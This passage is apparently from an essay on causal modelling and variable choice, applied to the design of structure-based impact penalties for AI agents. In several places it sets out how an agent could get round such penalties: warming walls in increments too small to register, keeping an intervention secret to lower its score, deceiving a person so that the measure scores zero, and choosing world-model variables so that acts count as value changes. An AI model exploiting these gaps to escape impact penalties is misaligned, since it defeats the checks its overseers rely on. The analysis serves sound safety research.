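The constructions also don't show that all models are equally good. Adding a variable makes a model more complex, and the modeller needs evidence that the variable belongs there, which can be hard to get. Willig and colleagues tried to recover the number of mechanisms connecting two variables from unlabelled data. Each dataset mixed points from one to four linear mechanisms, with about 500 points from each mechanism. They could not choose the number by how well it fit the data, because extra mechanisms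 usually reduce the error by fitting noise. Instead, they assumed that the noise had a particular distribution and accepted a number only if the leftover errors matched it. When the mechanisms were equally common, the method found the right number in 81 of 100 datasets with one mechanism, 54 with two, 22 with three and 7 with four. With two or more mechanisms, most failures were cases where the method gave no answer. An agent that has never seen inside the heater would have a similar problem learning about W from temperatures alone, whereas it could learn about D by looking at the wall.

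A model can also contain the wrong variables. In an example from *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, a coin decides which plants get a daily dose of sugar dissolved in water, and the other plants get nothing. A researcher who records only the sugar, and assumes that nothing else connects the groups with growth, will conclude that sugar makes plants grow. With variables for the coin, the sugar and the water, the same data support only the weaker conclusion that at least one of the three has an effect. Similarly, if an electrician always shuts a vent in the room when reversing the heater, an agent whose model includes the wiring but not the vent will attribute the whole change in temperature to the wiring.

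Evidence of this kind can rule out mistaken models, but all four models in the table are correct about the three acts. Choosing between them requires another standard, such as a preference for the simplest model that predicts well. Suppose nobody has touched the dial in one house for ten years. D has never varied there, so including it makes the model more complex without improving any prediction, and the simplest adequate model has only M, H and E. In a second house, the tenants turn the dial every day. Without D, the model would need a new equation for the heater each time, so D is worth including. An agent that chose its model this way would class the same turn of the dial as a mechanism change in the first house and a value change in the second. Extra caution about a dial that nobody ever touches may be reasonable, but the two heaters respond to their dials in exactly the same way, and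 the difference in score comes entirely from how often the residents turn them.

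## What happens when the same facts are described with different variables?

The models of the heated room differ in how many variables they contain, but the same act can be a mechanism change in one model and a value change in another even when the two are equally detailed. For example, a modeller may be able to calculate each model's variables from the other's, so that neither leaves out anything the other includes. In such cases, a designer could not settle whether the act changes a mechanism or a value by choosing the most detailed model that the evidence supports.

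### Four operations on an urn

Janzing and Garrido Mejia imagine an urn of blue and red balls, with a reserve of both colours beside it. A player can do four things: replace a red ball in the urn with a blue one, replace a blue ball with a red one, add a red ball, or remove a red ball. No single operation changes only the number of blue balls.

Under their definition, the blue count causes the red count if some of the available actions change the blue count but preserve the relation between the counts, and all the others leave the blue count alone but change the relation. Suppose the urn starts with five balls of each colour. Replacing a red ball with a blue one gives 6 blue and 4 red, and the opposite replacement gives 4 blue and 6 red. Both preserve the starting relation, red = 10 − blue. Adding a red ball leaves the blue count at 5 but changes the relation to red = 11 − blue, and removing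 one changes it to red = 9 − blue. The blue count therefore causes the red count, and adding a red ball is a mechanism change. The red count does not cause the blue count, because no single action changes the blue count and leaves the red count alone. The player would need two actions, adding a red ball and then replacing it with a blue one.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that this is a strange kind of causation. If the urn represented a chemical reaction that turns red molecules into blue ones, the product would be the cause and the raw material the effect. The two replacements are also symmetric between the colours, and they qualify as interventions on the number of blue balls only because the other two operations add and remove red balls. If those operations added and removed blue balls instead, the number of red balls would be the cause.

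This extension of the example is not in the paper. Someone could describe the same urn by its blue count and its total. This description has two variables, like the original, and the red count can be found by subtraction. Each replacement now changes only the blue count, while adding or removing a red ball changes only the total. Neither variable depends on the other, so both are root variables. Adding a red ball changes the total from 10 to 11, which is a value change.

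Describing the urn by its red count and total gives another result. Adding a red ball raises both variables by one and preserves the rule red = total − 5. Replacing a red ball with a blue one leaves the total at 10 but changes the rule to red = total − 6. By the same definition, the total now causes the red count, and the replacement is the action that changes a mechanism.

| Variables | Rule at the start | Add a red ball | Replace a red ball with a blue one |
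|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, red | red = 10 − blue | mechanism change | value change |
| Blue, total | none | value change | value change |
| Red, total | red = total − 5 | value change | mechanism change |

Suppose an agent has to make red balls the majority and pays a penalty for each equation it replaces. It can either add a red ball or replace a blue ball with a red one. If its world model contains the blue and red counts, it will replace a ball. If its world model contains the red count and the total, it will add one. With the blue count and the total, it has no structural reason to prefer either.

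### Translating a causal model

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem with the invented word "grue", which describes things that are either green and observed or blue and unobserved. Every observed emerald is both green and grue. *Counterfactuals and Grue* explains that the puzzle is why these observations support the claim that all emeralds are green but not the claim that they are all grue.

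Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and Grue Causal Variables*, looks at the corresponding problem for causal models. He starts from a result by Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, about two particles on a line. Each particle stays where it is until something moves it, and neither affects the other. Their positions are P₁ and P₂, but Spirtes also describes them with two new variables:

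C = 2P₁ + P₂

D = P₁ + 2P₂

The positions are easy to recover, since P₁ = (2C − D)/3 and P₂ = (2D − C)/3. C and D also keep their values until something intervenes, so their equations look as simple as the original ones.

However, which interventions count as "local" depends on the variables, because an intervention on one variable in either description is an intervention on two in the other. If the particles are at 2 and 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle alone to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6. Conversely, to lower C from 7 to 4 and keep D at 8, someone would have to move the first particle from 2 to 0 and the second from 3 to 4.

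Eberhardt extends this result to linear structural equation models in general. If x is the list of variables, B the matrix of their direct effects on one another and e the noise, such a model has the form x = Bx + e. Introducing new variables y = Tx, where T is any invertible matrix, gives

y = TBT⁻¹y + Te

which is again linear. The old and new effect matrices have the same eigenvalues, the numbers that determine whether feedback in the system dies down. A system that settles into an equilibrium in one description therefore does so in the other, and observing that it settles does not help to identify the right variables. Eberhardt takes Spirtes's result to suggest that there is no "correct" set of causal variables. He then asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, could help to select one.

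Spirtes considers an argument about interventions that favours using the particles' positions as variables. To change C alone, something would have to move two separate particles at the same moment by matching amounts. No signal could travel between them in time, so no mechanism could do this reliably. He accepts that this might make the positions the right variables here, but doubts that the argument extends to most uses of causal inference, for three reasons. Predictions about an intervention hold even if it happens by accident. People who pass a law or prescribe a drug often don't know which variable they are acting on. Many properties that interest social scientists, such as GDP and inflation, don't have separate locations.

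Arguments of this kind can conflict, as they do for the urn. An argument from location favours the blue and red counts, because the blue balls and the red balls are separate objects, whereas the total includes the blue balls. But an argument from what the player can do in one step favours the blue count and the total, because each of the player's four operations changes exactly one of them.

### Criteria for choosing variables

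Woodward's *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2015) assumes that some variables are better than others for causal analysis and defends several criteria for choosing them. Woodward thinks that once the goal is causal explanation, there is an objective answer to which variables serve it. Franklin-Hall's *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’* (2016) argues that his 2003 account of explanation lacked effective constraints on variables. If that is right, criteria for choosing variables are needed.

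One criterion, independent manipulability, requires that someone could set each variable to any value, whatever the values of the others. Janzing and Garrido Mejia give an example that clearly fails this requirement. The hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else must add up to 24, so nobody can set all four to 7. In the urn, any blue count is compatible with any red count, but an urn with 5 blue balls cannot have a total of 4. This slightly favors using the blue and red counts as variables, and therefore the verdict that adding a red ball changes a mechanism. The advantage is slight because the restriction has no effect until the urn runs out of red balls.

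Woodward also reports a suggestion by the philosopher David Danks that independent manipulability could mean having independent noise terms. To apply this to the urn, suppose the player flips a separate coin for each operation in each round. Let N₁ be the number of red balls replaced with blue ones minus the number of opposite replacements, and N₂ the number of red balls added minus the number removed. As long as the urn doesn't run out of either colour,

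blue = 5 + N₁

red = 10 − blue + N₂

total = 10 + N₂

The noise terms are N₁ and N₂ whether the modeller pairs the blue count with the red count or with the total. Both descriptions pass because the coin flips are independent.

A second criterion is that manipulating a variable should have a clear effect. Total cholesterol is the standard example of a variable that fails. Researchers once thought it caused heart attacks, but Spirtes explains that it is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which causes them, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents them. The effect of a drug that raises the total depends on which kind it raises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* describes a similar ambiguity in the claim that being female causes discrimination in hiring. The claim could refer to several variables, and manipulating each might have different consequences.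 Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* sets two conditions for a well-defined intervention. The effect the researcher wants to learn about must be well-defined, and the intervention must be a suitable way to learn about it.

The chance of drawing a red ball from the urn starts at 50%. Raising the blue count from 5 to 6 reduces it to about 45% if the red count stays at 5, but to 40% if the total stays at 10. The effect of the blue count on this chance is unclear until the modeller specifies the other variable. Spirtes makes the same point with two independent binary variables, A and B, and a third that records whether they differ. Changing the third variable alone means changing B if the model also contains A, and changing A if it also contains B. He sees no sense in which either pairing is more natural, and a randomised experiment would not reveal the ambiguity. All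 three descriptions of the urn specify a second variable, so the criterion cannot be used to choose between them.

Woodward's stability criterion, which favors variables whose causal relationships hold across a wide range of circumstances, is more decisive. The rule red = 10 − blue fails when someone adds or removes a ball, and red = total − 5 fails when someone replaces one. The blue count and the total have no causal relationship for these operations to disturb. But this is an odd way to satisfy the criterion, since Woodward also thinks a set of variables can be defective if it doesn't capture the dependencies that exist.

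The remaining criterion, sparseness, favours descriptions with few causal relationships. It also selects the blue count and the total, which need no arrow, while each of the other pairs needs one. Sparseness matters in practice because, as Spirtes shows, the "wrong" variables can make causes much harder to discover. If the particles' positions are independent and vary equally, C and D have a correlation of 0.8. Neither causes the other and they have no hidden common cause, but a researcher who knew only C and D would probably look for one.

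In another of his examples, A affects B through the equation B = 3A + e, where e is noise. Mixing A and B into two new variables, as with the positions, produces a model in which the new variables affect each other in a loop and have correlated noise. When Spirtes wrote, no known method could reliably recover such a model from data. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, use statistically independent components of the data to detect badly defined variables. In the urn example, the independent components N₁ and N₂ correspond to changes in the blue count and the total.

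### Which acts a new description can absorb

Both stability and sparseness favour the description in which none of the player's operations changes a mechanism. Researchers want relationships that are hard to disturb because these support reliable predictions. But if a designer chooses an agent's variables on the same grounds, an impact measure's structural penalty will detect fewer changes, and in the urn it will detect none.

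The sparsest description also depends on who adds and removes the balls. Suppose one supplier handles only blue balls and another handles only red ones. The blue and red counts are now independent, so a description using those two variables needs no arrow between them. Adding a red ball is then a value change, although it was a mechanism change when the same two variables were used earlier. If the variables are instead the blue count and the total, adding a red ball changes the rule total = blue + 5 to total = blue + 6.

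But changing variables without changing the level of detail cannot turn every mechanism change into a value change. It works for the urn because adding a red ball raises the red count by one whatever the blue count is, so a single new value of the total can represent the act's effect at every blue count. The effect of reversing the heater depends on whether the heater is on. If it is on, reversing it makes the evening ten degrees colder, and if it is off, reversing it makes no difference.

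Suppose a modeller keeps the morning temperature M and the heater's state H, but replaces the evening temperature E with a new variable V from which E can still be calculated, given M and H. For the reversal to be a value change, V would have to be a root variable, with one value before the reversal and another afterwards, whatever M and H were. But V has to stay the same when the heater is off, because the reversal then doesn't affect the evening temperature, and it has to change when the heater is on, because the evening temperature changes. No V can meet all these requirements, so the reversal remains a mechanism change however the modeller redefines E. The same argument applies to turning the dial if the modeller keeps M and redefines H, because on a 22-degree morning the heater is off at either setting. To turn either act into a value change, the modeller would have to do more than redefine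 the variable it affects, such as add the wiring or the dial's setting to the model.

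## How do level of detail and time scale decide the verdict?

A detailed model of a room, which includes the dial's setting or the heater's wiring, can differ from a coarser model about which acts change a mechanism, even when both are accurate. Causal abstraction makes this joint accuracy precise by mapping the detailed causal model to the coarser one in a way that keeps the effects of interventions consistent. In the heated room, this requirement rules out one of the four models compared earlier, but the other three meet it and still differ about which acts change a mechanism.

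### Matching predictions

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, use two maps. The map τ turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, and ω does the same for interventions. There are then two ways to predict the coarse result of a detailed intervention i. One can work out the result in the detailed model and translate it with τ, or translate i with ω and work out the result in the coarse model. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if the answers always match:

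τ(P_detailed(i)) = P_coarse(ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i

Here P is the distribution each model predicts after the intervention. Total cholesterol is an example of this kind of failure, because two diets can raise it by the same amount but have opposite effects on the heart.

The map ω also has to preserve order. If one intervention does everything that another does and then fixes further variables, the same must be true of their translations. In an example from Rubenstein and colleagues, two causes always cancel out, so their sum is 0 when nobody intervenes. Without the order condition, ω could translate the absence of intervention as setting the sum to 0, and translate fixing one of the causes as no intervention. The coarse model's predictions would all be right, but an impact measure would use the disturbed system as its baseline.

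To apply the test to the room, let the detailed model contain M, H and E, and the coarse model only H and E. Opening the window sets M to 15, which gives H = 1 and E = 20. Rubenstein and colleagues consider only hard interventions, so the coarse model has to represent this action by fixing E at 20. If someone also forces the heater off, the detailed model predicts an evening temperature of 15 degrees, while the coarse model still has E fixed at 20. The coarse model therefore fails for any agent that can open the window. If nobody could intervene on M, a modeller could safely marginalise it out, as Rubenstein and colleagues prove for models without cycles.

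The same argument rules out every model that omits something the agent can act on. In a model without D, the counterpart of turning the dial has to keep the heater off. This is wrong if someone also opens the window, because 15 degrees is cold enough to start the heater even at the new setting. In a model without W, the counterpart of reversing the heater has to keep the evening at 13 degrees, which is wrong if someone also switches the heater off. Only the model with all five variables passes, and in that model all three acts are value changes.

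Allowing soft interventions makes the test easier to pass. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to allow them, which is that causal models have general interventions as well as those that fix values. Opening the window can then correspond to a new equation in the small model, E = 15 + 5H, which correctly gives 15 degrees with the heater off. But the small model still fails when the agent both opens the window and turns the dial to 16. In the detailed model the heater stays on and the evening temperature reaches 20 degrees, while in the small model turning the dial sets H to 0, so the temperature reaches only 15.

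The model with M, H and E handles all these combinations. Turning the dial becomes the rule "on if M < 16", reversing the heater becomes E = M − 5H, and the two combine correctly with each other and with the open window. Requiring consistency therefore rules out the one model in which the window scored above the dial. The three larger models agree on every combination of the acts, but the dial and the reversal are mechanism changes in the smallest and value changes in the largest. Rubenstein and colleagues offer no criterion for choosing among exact transformations, and they write that there is no "correct" model.

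### Acts with no coarse counterpart

In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformations are too permissive, for two reasons. First, the right choice of probabilities can hide a real difference between two models. For example, according to *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), a modeller can rearrange equally probable values and still have an exact transformation, even if the rearrangement has no causal meaning. Second, a modeller who can choose ω freely can use it to hide differences between the interventions that the two models allow.

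Their stricter definition derives ω from τ. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the rule. Fixing some detailed variables leaves a set of detailed states possible, and τ maps this set to a set of coarse states. If these are exactly the coarse states in which certain variables have certain values, the intervention's counterpart fixes those variables at those values. Otherwise, the intervention has no counterpart.

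Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters and two advertisements that a campaign can air. The voters form three groups of 33, and members of each group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The coarse model replaces individual votes with three group totals. Airing an advertisement is the same intervention in both models, but Beckers and Halpern find it unclear what should correspond to making a single voter vote yes. The rule explains this difficulty, since that intervention allows the group's total to be anything from 1 to 33. Fixing the total would allow only one value, and leaving it alone would also allow 0, so neither is a counterpart.

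In the detailed model, making one voter vote yes is a mechanism change, because that vote no longer depends on the advertisements. The coarse model has no corresponding intervention, so there is nothing to score. Beckers and Halpern avoid the problem by allowing interventions only on the advertisements, and they describe the allowed interventions as those "that we care about for some reason or other". A modeller can restrict interventions in this way, but an agent's designer has to account for anything the agent can do.

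A similar test applies to acts that alter an equation without fixing a variable. Such an act has a coarse counterpart if detailed states that look the same in the coarse model lead to results that also look the same there after the act. Both papers discuss linear models in which averages meet this condition. In these models, the average effect depends only on the average cause if every individual cause has the same total effect.

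Suppose two heaters in adjoining rooms run at powers of W₁ and W₂ kilowatts. Each kilowatt warms the heater's own room by four degrees and the room next door by one, from a starting temperature of 10:

Z₁ = 10 + 4W₁ + W₂

Z₂ = 10 + W₁ + 4W₂

A kilowatt adds five degrees in total whichever heater supplies it, so the average temperature is 10 + 5 × the average power. An agent could open the door between the rooms, so that each kilowatt adds three degrees to the heater's own room and two to the other. It could remove insulation, so that each kilowatt adds three degrees to the heater's own room and one to the other. Or it could push a sofa in front of the first heater, so that each kilowatt from that heater adds two degrees to its own room and none to the other.

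| Act | Detailed equations replaced | Average temperature afterwards | Coarse equations replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door between the rooms | 2 | 10 + 5 × average power | 0 |
| Strip out insulation | 2 | 10 + 4 × average power | 1 |
| Push a sofa in front of the first heater | 2 | depends on which heater is running | undefined |

All three acts replace both detailed equations. Opening the door only moves heat around, so it does not change the coarse equation. Stripping out insulation replaces the coarse equation with a well-defined new one that has a smaller coefficient. The sofa has no well-defined coarse counterpart, because the average temperature then depends on how the power is split between the heaters. At an average power of one kilowatt, the average temperature is 13.5 degrees if both heaters run equally, 12 if only the first runs, and 15 if only the second does.

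Whether a counterpart exists also depends on how people use the heaters. If one switch always runs both at the same power, the average temperature with the sofa in place is 10 + 3.5 × the average power, and pushing the sofa counts as one mechanism change. Rubenstein and colleagues note more generally that their transformations would stop being exact if they allowed more interventions.

### Averages that hide the act

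Averaging variables can also lead to two verdicts on what looks like one act. Janzing and Garrido Mejia use four variables and two equations, Y₁ = X₁ and X₂ = Y₂. The X's could be the kitchen temperatures in two flats, and the Y's the bedroom temperatures. In the first flat the bedroom follows the kitchen, and in the second the kitchen follows the bedroom. If all four rooms start at 18 degrees, the kitchen average equals the bedroom average.

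Raising X₁ by two degrees also raises Y₁ by two, so both averages rise by one and remain equal. Raising X₂ by two degrees has no effect on either bedroom, so only the kitchen average rises by one. In a model that contains only the averages, the agent has taken the same action both times, raising the average kitchen temperature by one degree. But the first action preserves the relation between the averages, as a value change would, while the second breaks it, as a mechanism change would.

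Even the direction of causation depends on where people act. Someone who heats rooms only in the first flat will conclude that the kitchen average affects the bedroom average, and someone who heats rooms only in the second will conclude the opposite. The detailed model removes the confusion, because X₁ is a root variable and X₂ is not. But an agent that plans with averages could not tell how large its penalty would be until it knew which kitchen it would heat.

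### Kinds of causal relation

Averaging makes a model coarser by grouping variables, whereas Willig and colleagues group mechanisms. Their meta-causal state is a table with a row and a column for every variable. Each entry gives the type of influence one variable has on another, such as "raises", "lowers" or "none". An identification function determines these types from the environment's current state and the rule for how the environment changes. A meta-causal model describes how one table changes into another.

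A designer could count changed entries instead of replaced equations. In the heated room, a warmer morning lowers H, and a running heater raises E. Turning the dial changes neither type, so it scores 0. Reversing the heater makes H lower E, which scores 1, and pulling the plug removes the influence of M on H, which also scores 1. These scores seem closer to most people's judgement than those of the structural Hamming distance, which cannot detect the reversal. But Willig and colleagues deliberately put no restrictions on the identification function, so a modeller who treated "switches on below 20" and "switches on below 16" as separate types would also score turning the dial as 1.

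Their game of tag has two players, A and B, who each move in response to the other. Throughout the game, the causal graph has an arrow in each direction, one of type "chasing" and the other of type "escaping". The types swap when A tags B. An observer can identify them by checking whether A is moving towards B, which takes one observation if the players' directions of movement are visible and two if only their positions are. Whether a tag changes a mechanism depends on the model's variables. If the model has a variable for whose turn it is to chase, both players follow one unchanging rule and a tag only changes that variable's value. If it doesn't, a tag replaces both players' rules of movement.

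Counting types can also reverse the verdict of the equation count. In the earlier stress model, an outside stressor that pushes someone's stress level above about a half replaces no equation, but it switches the effect of stress on itself from suppressing to reinforcing. Willig and colleagues also imagine a drug that makes the effect suppressing at every level. Giving it to someone already calm would replace an equation but leave the current type unchanged. The equation count therefore penalises only the drug, while a count of changes in current type penalises only the stressor.

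It isn't obvious which count a designer should prefer. The stressed person stays stressed after the stressor has gone, while the calm person who took the drug notices nothing. But the drug would affect how that person responds to a later stressor, and such responses were the reason for counting mechanisms.

An agent would also have to learn the types. The method described earlier for counting the mechanisms in a dataset gave an answer for only 8 of the 100 datasets with four mechanisms, and 7 of those answers were correct. When some mechanisms supplied up to 20% more or fewer points than average, it gave 13 answers and again got 7 right. Willig and colleagues leave extending the method to whole graphs for future work, since the causes of each variable, the equations and the assignment of data points to states could then all be unknown at once.

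### Graphs that depend on the current state

An agent that acts on its surroundings can learn more than one that only watches. In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) built an agent whose world model contains several causal graphs and a map from the current state to the graph that applies. For example, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked, so just one of the graphs has an arrow from pushing to opening. The agent earns a curiosity reward for intervening in states where it is unsure which arrows exist.

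Zhao and colleagues prove that such an agent can recover the correct division into states, up to the names of the states. The proof assumes that pooling data from several graphs produces a graph with all of their arrows. Under this assumption, wrongly merging states adds unnecessary arrows, so a preference for sparse graphs favors keeping the states separate. To determine an arrow's direction, the agent also needs an intervention on exactly one of the two variables the arrow connects.

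The agent was tested in a simulated chemical environment, where the state of the objects determines the causal graph, and on a task with a robot arm. In one chemical setting, with two variables corrupted by noise, the agent's predictions in unfamiliar states were 63% accurate. Two methods that learn a single fixed graph reached 36% and 38%. With six corrupted variables the gap was smaller, at 50% against 42% and 46%. In the robot task the agent earned an average reward of 3.19, compared with 2.85 for the best competing method. But its lead in prediction over FCDL, an earlier method that also lets the graph depend on the state, was always smaller than the reported variation across eight runs. The results are therefore better evidence for letting the graph depend on the state than for this particular way of learning it.

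In such a world model, unlocking the door is a mechanism change if the designer applies the structural penalty to the graph currently in force. It is a value change if the penalty applies to the whole collection of graphs and the map that selects among them, because Zhao and colleagues assume that this larger structure never changes. They write that apparent changes of mechanism often result from seeing a fixed mechanism "through a narrow observational window".

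Neither choice works well for the heater. The definition requires different states to have graphs with different arrows, so an agent of this kind could never register the reversed heater as a switch of graph. The agent can also represent one graph as two states. When Zhao and colleagues allowed four states in an environment that had two, some of the learned states had very similar graphs. This does little harm to prediction, but a penalty for every change of state would sometimes apply when nothing in the room had changed.

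### Slow variables as parameters

The observational window can be narrow in time as well. Rubenstein and colleagues show that a model of a changing process can have an exact transformation into a model of where the process settles. In the simplest case, a quantity follows

Xₜ₊₁ = aXₜ + e

where a lies between −1 and 1 and e stays the same at every step. Whatever its starting value, X approaches e/(1 − a). A modeller who cares only about the settled value can replace the whole sequence with this one number. They connect the result to a common interpretation of causal models, as descriptions of processes that settle quickly compared with their surroundings. The surroundings can change too, but slowly enough for the modeller to treat them as constant.

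Suppose a room has thick stone walls at a temperature of K degrees, and each hour the air moves halfway towards the temperature of the walls. With K at 16, the rule for the air temperature T is

Tₜ₊₁ = ½Tₜ + 8

Air that starts at 20 degrees cools to 18, then 17, then 16.5, and settles at 8/(1 − ½) = 16. If an agent keeps the heating high all winter and warms the walls to 18 degrees, the constant in the rule rises from 8 to 9, and the air settles at 18.

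| Model | Treatment of the walls | Warming the walls |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly, over one evening | a constant in the rule for T | mechanism change |
| Settled air temperature only | left out, so T is a root variable | value change |
| Monthly, over several years | a variable that responds to heating and season | value change |

As with the dial's setting, we treat K in whichever way gives the simplest model that predicts well. For K, that depends on the time span. The walls hardly change over a single evening, but over several years a model without them would predict badly.

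Brief acts raise the opposite problem. If the agent opens a window and cools the air to 10 degrees for a moment, the air warms to 13, then 14.5, and soon approaches 16 again. The interventions in the theorem of Rubenstein and colleagues hold a variable at one value for all time, so this act has no counterpart in the model of settled temperatures. In a similar example from Janzing and Garrido Mejia, someone persuades a resident not to start the dishwasher. If the resident only delays it until the evening, electricity use changes in two hours, but the total for the day stays the same.

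Their theorem applies only to processes that always settle in the same place, so it doesn't cover every brief act. The stress model has two resting points, one near 0 and one near 1, and a stressor at full strength for two steps can move someone from the lower one to the higher one for good. In a model of settled stress levels, the person would have changed permanently, even after the stressor had ended. Willig and colleagues expect similar cases in economics, where the effects of a financial crisis can outlast the crisis.

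If an agent builds its world model to suit its planning horizon, the horizon determines how a structure-based impact measure classifies these acts. An agent that plans one evening ahead treats the walls' temperature as a constant, so the measure penalizes it for warming them. There is no penalty if the agent plans years ahead, because it then treats the temperature as a variable. This seems backwards, since the measure is supposed to discourage lasting changes and the agent with the longer horizon is the one that could warm the walls on purpose.

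The agent with the short horizon can escape the penalty in a different way. Suppose each evening's heating warms the walls by a hundredth of a degree. If the measure ignores changes that small, the agent can warm the walls by two degrees over 200 evenings without any penalty. If the measure counts every change, the agent is penalized for a mechanism change every evening, but so is almost any agent that acts, because most actions slightly affect something that changes slowly.

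A designer could separate the two horizons and classify every act by a one-day model, however far ahead the agent plans. The walls would then count as part of a mechanism for every agent. So would anything else that stays roughly constant for a day, including a garden's soil, a company's savings, and the habits of a person the agent talks to every morning.

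## Is a person's decision rule a mechanism or a variable?

A person's decision rule is the function from what they observe to what they choose. An agent that talks to someone every morning can affect their choices by telling them something or by getting them into a habit. Many people would consider the habit the deeper influence, but a structure-based measure gives that result only if the agent's world model includes some parts of the person's psychology and omits others.

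### A belief and a threshold

Suppose a company sometimes offers a person a free trial of a magazine. Let O be 1 if an offer arrives and A be 1 if the person accepts it. Let b be the probability that the person gives to the offer being worthwhile, and t the threshold that b has to exceed:

A = 1 if O = 1 and b > t, otherwise 0

At first b is 0.4 and t is 0.5, so the person declines. An agent could send a message that raises b to 0.7. Or it could get the person to try so many similar offers that accepting becomes a habit and t falls to 0.3. The person accepts in either case, because b now exceeds t.

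If the model omits b and t, the person's rule starts as A = 0, since they decline whatever arrives. The message and the habit both replace this with A = O, so both are mechanism changes. If the model includes only b, the rule is "accept if b > 0.5". The message then only gives b a new value, while the habit changes the rule to "accept if b > 0.3". If the model includes both variables, neither act changes the rule.

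A modeller could also include t and omit b. The rule would then be "accept if t < 0.4", and the message would change it to "accept if t < 0.7".

| Variables besides O and A | Send the message | Form the habit |
|---|---|---|
| none | mechanism change | mechanism change |
| b | value change | mechanism change |
| t | mechanism change | value change |
| b and t | value change | value change |

This is the same pattern as for the morning temperature and the heater's dial, but b and t are harder to observe. A single acceptance shows only that b is greater than t. To find out which one changed, the agent could make a second offer that the person knows is worthwhile 35% of the time. Someone with the habit would accept it, because 0.35 is above 0.3, but someone who had only read the message would decline.

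The second offer also suggests that the habit might matter more because it affects how the person responds to offers the message didn't mention. But this depends on what b and t stand for. If b is the person's trust in the company, one message can change how they respond to everything the company sells, while a threshold might apply only to magazines.

The message can change only the value of b, or it can also change how the person responds to evidence. Suppose the person updates b by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that the offer is worthwhile by how much more likely the message is if the offer is worthwhile than if it is not. The odds start at 0.4 to 0.6, so a message that is 3.5 times as likely if the offer is worthwhile raises b to 0.7, and the person goes on responding to evidence in the same way. An agent could instead persuade them to ignore all later evidence, so that b stays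 at 0.7 whatever they learn. That replaces the equation for b, but a model can represent the difference between the two cases only if it includes evidence as a direct cause of b.

### Rules that respond to other rules

In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary (object-level) variable has its own mechanism variable, so a decision rule is both a mechanism and the value of a variable. Hammond and colleagues also draw arrows from other mechanism variables into a decision's mechanism variable, because people choose their rules in response to how the world works and the rules others follow.

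Their main example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and chooses whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to hire the worker, knowing their education but not their temperament. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university lowers the payoff by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker. The game has several equilibria, which are combinations of rules where neither side could do better by changing only its own rule. In one, nobody goes to university, and the firm's rule is to hire anyone without a degree and reject anyone with one.

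Now suppose that a lottery sends half of all workers to university, regardless of temperament. If the firm knows about the lottery when it chooses its rule, it hires everyone, because a degree is no evidence of temperament. The worker's expected payoff is then 5 − 0.75 = 4.25, where 0.75 is the average cost of university. If the lottery is secret, the firm keeps rejecting graduates, and the worker's expected payoff is only 2.5 − 0.75 = 1.75.

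Hammond and colleagues call the announced lottery a pre-policy intervention and model it as an intervention on a mechanism variable, so its effects can reach other people's rules. They call the secret lottery a post-policy intervention and model it as an intervention on an object-level variable. Despite the names, they attribute the difference to what people know when they choose their rules, not to the order of events.

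An impact measure that counts changed decision rules would give the secret lottery a score of 1, for the worker's rule. The announced lottery would score 2, because the firm changes its rule too. An agent running the lottery would therefore have a reason to keep it secret, although both the worker and the firm do worse under secrecy. The designer could avoid this by counting only the rules the agent replaces directly. But then a new tax would score 1 even if it led a million people to change how they shop.

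But the equation count assumes modularity, meaning that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. *Discovering Agents* concludes that this assumption fails for any mechanism that is an agent's decision rule or that affects an agent's choice of rule. It suggests that data about societies will often include such mechanisms.

The count can also depend on which equilibrium people are in. In another equilibrium of the job market, nobody goes to university and the firm would hire anyone, with or without a degree. Announcing the lottery then doesn't change the firm's rule, and the score is 1. Forecasting the score therefore requires an assumption about how people choose among equilibria. Hammond and colleagues deliberately leave this open and give a set of answers.

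### Changes that only some people know about

Mishra and colleagues allow for interventions that only some people know about. In one of their examples, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get one year each, and if both defect, they get two years each. If only one cooperates, that prisoner gets five years and the other goes free. Someone tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate.

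Mishra and colleagues describe two ways to arrange this. The new sentence can be real but hidden from Bob, or the authorities can announce it and withdraw it once Alice has chosen. In either case, Alice believes that if Bob cooperates, she will go free whether she cooperates or defects, so she no longer has a reason to defect if she expects him to cooperate. If she chooses at random between cooperating and defecting while Bob defects, the expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5.

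After the authorities withdraw the offer, the prison sentences and rules are the same as they were at the start, and only Alice's decision rule has changed. An impact measure that leaves decision rules out of its model therefore gives this kind of deception a score of 0.

Penalising only interventions on mechanism variables wouldn't solve the problem either, because the same change can often be represented as an intervention on an object-level variable or on a mechanism variable. Mishra and colleagues move the job market to "EffortVille", a town where everybody is hard-working. They can represent the move by setting the worker's temperament to "hard-working" or by giving temperament a new distribution. If both sides know about the move before they choose their decision rules, they can adapt those rules to it under either representation. So an intervention that only sets an object-level variable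 can lead people to adopt new decision rules.

### One round or every round

*Discovering Agents* makes the two levels concrete by imagining the same situation repeated many times. A mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. If it always chooses right, it gets the cheese in 70% of rounds.

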